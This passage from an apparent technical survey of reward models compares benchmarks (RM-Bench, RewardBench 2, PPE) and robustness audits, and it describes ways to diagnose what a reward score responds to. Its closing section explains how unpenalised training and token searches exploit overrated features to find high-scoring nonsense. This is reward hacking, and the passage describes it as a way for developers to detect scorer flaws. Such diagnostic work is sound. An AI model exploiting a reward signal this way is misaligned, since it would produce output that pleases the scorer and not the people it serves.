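| Synonyms | −0.045 | 0.266 |
| Longer version | 0.089 | 0.774 |
| Markdown formatting | 0.081 | 0.906 |
| Translation | −0.081 | 0.458 |
| Translation, longer and formatted | 0.006 | 0.696 |

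All of SOLAR's drops are significant, and its drops for length and formatting are the largest of any scorer in the audit. None of the Tülu model's drops is significant. Two models are too few to show whether DPO scorers are more fragile than others.

The scale of the implicit reward further complicates such comparisons. If a change of wording halves a gap from 1.2 to 0.6, confidence falls from 0.77 to 0.65. Leaving out a β of 0.1 makes the same gaps 12 and 6, so confidence falls only from 0.99999 to 0.998. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects only part of this distortion.

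To test whether the audit is predictive, Zang and colleagues took five low-risk and five high-risk scorers and used each to train two policies, one with ordinary text and one with altered text. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The rank correlation between a scorer's risk and the win rate of the altered-text policy was −0.881. This is strong, but choosing scorers from the two ends of the range tends to strengthen a correlation, and the policies were trained on the same *RM-Bench* chat data the audit used. The result also concerns how much altered text harms a policy, not how good the policy is.

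*RMGAP* measures stability more simply, by counting how often the scorer puts an item's four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt. The two DPO scorers it tested did so in 59% and 56% of cases, close to the 60% for the most consistent explicit model, even though their accuracy was only about 55%. Consistency means little without accuracy, because a scorer that ignored the prompt would order the responses the same way every time.

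### What three benchmarks measure

*RM-Bench* tests whether a scorer judges answers by content or by style. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. In the "easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" ones the wrong answer does. The scorer with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 89.0% on the easy comparisons and 46.6% on the hard ones.

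The two DPO models from the audit also differ on these comparisons. Tülu 2 DPO 13B scored 86.9% on the easy comparisons and 37.7% on the hard ones, so it strongly favours elaborate answers. SOLAR scored 57.5% and 69.4%, which suggests it prefers plain answers. Reward Auditor found no weakness in the Tülu model because the audit alters both responses in the same way, so any bonus the change earns cancels out.

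*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests scorers on 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six categories, the scorer must give the one right answer a higher score than three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth category, Ties, uses questions with several right answers and tests whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. For a prompt that asks for a colour of the rainbow, a scorer might give "red" 3.0, "green" 2.8 and "brown" 2.7. Both right answers beat the wrong one, but the scorer loses marks because the 0.1 margin between "green" and "brown" is smaller than the arbitrary 0.2 difference between "red" and "green".

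Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark of Frick and colleagues, combines 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users with 2,555 prompts that each have 32 responses of known correctness. All three teams tested whether their benchmark predicts results after selection or training:

| Benchmark | Use of the scores | Reward models | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RM-Bench* | PPO | 4 | 0.55 |
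| *RewardBench 2* | Best of 16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| *RewardBench 2* | PPO | 17 | rough signal only |
| PPE | DPO on pairs the model labelled | 9 | 0.77 |

The *RM-Bench* figure is the least certain. Its p-value of 0.07 is consistent with 12 data points, presumably four models on three kinds of task, and these are not independent. Even if they were, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.85. The same test gave 0.21 for the original RewardBench of Lambert and colleagues, but with so few points the difference could be due to chance.

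*RewardBench 2* tested far more reward models in best-of-n selection than in PPO training, and selection is also closer to what the benchmark measures. In PPO, reward models scoring between about 50 and 68 all produced similarly good policies, provided they suited the policy being trained. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO, or when its post-training lineage differed from the policy's. For example, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did poorly with a Tülu 3 policy, although both descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise copying the recipe of a high-ranking reward model instead of using the model itself. An implicit reward may often share the policy's lineage, since developers tend to apply it to the model it came from or a close relative.

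PPE trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on pairs labelled by each of nine reward models, then collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users on the resulting policies. A reward model's accuracy on single pairs predicted these votes best, while its accuracy at ranking whole systems predicted almost nothing. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B put 20 chat models in nearly the right order on difficult prompts (a rank correlation of 0.95), but it chose the better response in only 57% of pairs, and the policy trained on its labels was no better than the starting model. Averaging over many responses had hidden the mistakes on single ones, as it does with BLEU.

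A scorer's result in its weakest category also predicted the votes better than its average did, probably because training can exploit any weak spot. But with only nine models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers examined more than 70 combinations of metric and category. The team that made the two most successful reward models shares members with the team that made the benchmark.

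Five reward models appear both among *RM-Bench*'s top 20 and in the PPE training experiment, which allows a rough cross-check:

| Reward model | *RM-Bench* accuracy | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 69.5% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 69.0% | 1200 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68.3% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67.1% | 1204 |

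The starting model scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Of the five scorers, the one with the highest accuracy on *RM-Bench* gave no improvement, and the one with the lowest gave the largest. This shows that a lead of two or three points on the benchmark is no reason to prefer one scorer for training. It doesn't refute the benchmark, because the accuracies are close together and Arena users may reward the elaborate style that *RM-Bench* penalises.

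The training experiments behind all three benchmarks used explicit reward models, so their correlations may not hold for implicit rewards. Results for implicit rewards also vary by benchmark. DPO scorers beat comparable explicit models by 2 to 5 points on *RM-Bench* but trailed them on *RMGAP*.

### Finding what a score responds to

A scorer can rank a pair correctly for a bad reason, such as the answer's length. The most direct way to find out is to change one feature and score the text again. In an example from *RM-Bench*, an explicit reward model gives 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause to the wrong version raises the score to 4.66. Repeating such edits over many prompts gives an average effect for each feature, but only for features that somebody thought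 to test.

Token attributions divide a score among the words of a response. The implicit reward comes with such a division, but many divisions fit the same preferences (see the section on token scores). An explicit reward model doesn't provide one. One substitute is to score a text as it grows, word by word. In Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, "I love to" scores 2.17, "I love to walk" scores −0.39 and "I love to walk the dog" scores 2.31, for no clear reason. Reward models learn from complete responses, so their scores for fragments may have little to do with what each word contributes to the finished text. Another substitute is to delete words one at a time, but this can also produce broken sentences unlike anything in the training data.

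Gradient methods avoid broken sentences. Integrated gradients, for example, gradually moves the vectors representing the words from a neutral baseline to their actual values and records how much each contributes to the change in score. The contributions add up to the total change, but they depend on the choice of baseline. They also show which parts of the text the score comes from, but not why. A large contribution from a heading could mean that the scorer rewards headings or that it rewards the topic the heading names.

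A scorer's correctness score may not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even when the scorer rates other qualities separately. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, for example, returns one score for correctness and another for verbosity. On *RM-Bench*, its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only on safety prompts. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

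A developer can also look for text with extreme scores. The simplest way is to sample many thousands of responses and read those with the highest and lowest scores. A short training run with no penalty for diverging from the reference model finds more extreme examples, because the policy soon repeats whatever the scorer overrates. Automated searches that replace one token after another to raise the score find even more extreme examples.

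An implicit reward can give its highest scores to strings that no policy in use would write, so the search should keep only text above some minimum probability under the current policy. Any high-scoring nonsense it then finds is a definite flaw for the developer to fix. Even if it finds none, a different starting text or a longer search might still turn some up.
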